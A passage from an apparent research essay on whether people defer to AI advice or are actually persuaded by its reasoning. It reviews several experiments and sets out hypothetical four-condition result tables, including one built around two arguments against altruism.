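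The third experiment is better evidence for surrender. Shaw and Nave reasoned that if people defer because they think the AI is accurate, they should defer less once they learn about its errors. With incentives and feedback, people answered 64% of questions correctly without the assistant and 63% with access to it, so it no longer helped them. Yet those who consulted it followed 58% of its wrong answers. That figure includes mistakes they would have made alone, and they had only seven questions in which to learn how unreliable it was.

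Marcoccia and colleagues note that people usually give too little weight to advice, moving only about a third of the way toward an adviser's opinion. Their participants relied on AI much more heavily. This supports the surrender reading, but the questions were about film details that most people didn't know, so almost any adviser would have seemed worth following.

Both readings could be right about different parts of the process, since people may respond to the evidence an AI presents while taking its word that the evidence is real. A response to strong arguments would support the optimistic reading, and a response to weak arguments would support the pessimistic one. However, most of the experiments relied on by Stafford and by Shaw and Nave did not compare strong arguments with weak ones.

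### Reading the whole pattern of results

An experiment with four conditions can distinguish most of these possibilities. The figures below are hypothetical belief changes in points. In this hypothetical example, the strong and weak arguments match in length and tone, and blind graders have confirmed that they differ in quality.

| Strong | Weak | Bare assertion | No message | What the pattern supports |
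|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 6 | 5 | 0 | People weigh the reasons |
| 18 | 18 | 18 | 0 | People take the AI's word, and the arguments add nothing |
| 18 | 18 | 5 | 0 | People respond to arguments, but miss the flaw or give it no weight |
| 18 | 6 | 18 | 0 | People trust the AI until a weak argument gives them a reason not to |
| 18 | −6 | 5 | 0 | People expect the AI's best argument and treat a weak one as a bad sign |
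| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | People distrust the AI or have no room left to move |
| 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 | The change does not come from the message |

If a bare assertion persuades people as much as either the strong or the weak argument, they have accepted the AI's conclusion without being influenced by its reasoning. Krügel and colleagues' study of moral advice fits this pattern, because ChatGPT's advice had about as much influence without an argument as with one. Researchers could then test whether people's deference was reasonable by telling them that a coin toss chose the AI's side.

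If a bare assertion does little to change beliefs and weak arguments work as well as strong ones, people really have accepted bad reasoning. This pattern best fits the phrase "uncritical acceptance of reasoning", provided people could have seen the flaw. Jones and colleagues found part of this pattern. Among people who had been confidently right, their AI's unsound arguments for wrong answers persuaded far more than one-line hints did.

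The two arguments against altruism show why all the conditions matter. Suppose an AI gives some people the valid pleasure argument and others the values argument, which equivocates on "interests", and both groups move 15 points toward the conclusion that no deliberate act is altruistic. That flat slope is very weak evidence of uncritical acceptance. The pleasure argument has a doubtful premise and the values argument has a faulty inference, so a careful reader would hardly move after either one, which makes the ideal slope close to zero too. The 15-point shift is more suspicious than the slope, because trust in the AI could justify it only if the AI had a good record on such questions, and nobody can measure that record while philosophers still disagree about the answers.

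One remedy is to recruit people who have agreed in a survey that everyone acts only for pleasure, but who still think some deliberate acts are altruistic. The pleasure argument should be decisive for them, but the values argument should still give them no reason to change their minds. Half of them could read a note explaining that "one's own interests" can mean either one's own benefit or whatever one cares about.

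| | Pleasure argument | Values argument | Bare assertion | No message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the note | 15 | 15 | 3 | 0 |
| With the note | 15 | 5 | 3 | 0 |

In these invented results, the note removes most of the effect of the values argument, but the pleasure argument stays as persuasive as before. People without the note accepted a fallacy because they missed a change of meaning, and people who knew about the two meanings mostly rejected it. Uncritical acceptance would be the best remaining explanation if the values argument still moved people 15 points with the note, even though they could explain both meanings afterwards and knew that a coin toss had chosen the AI's side.
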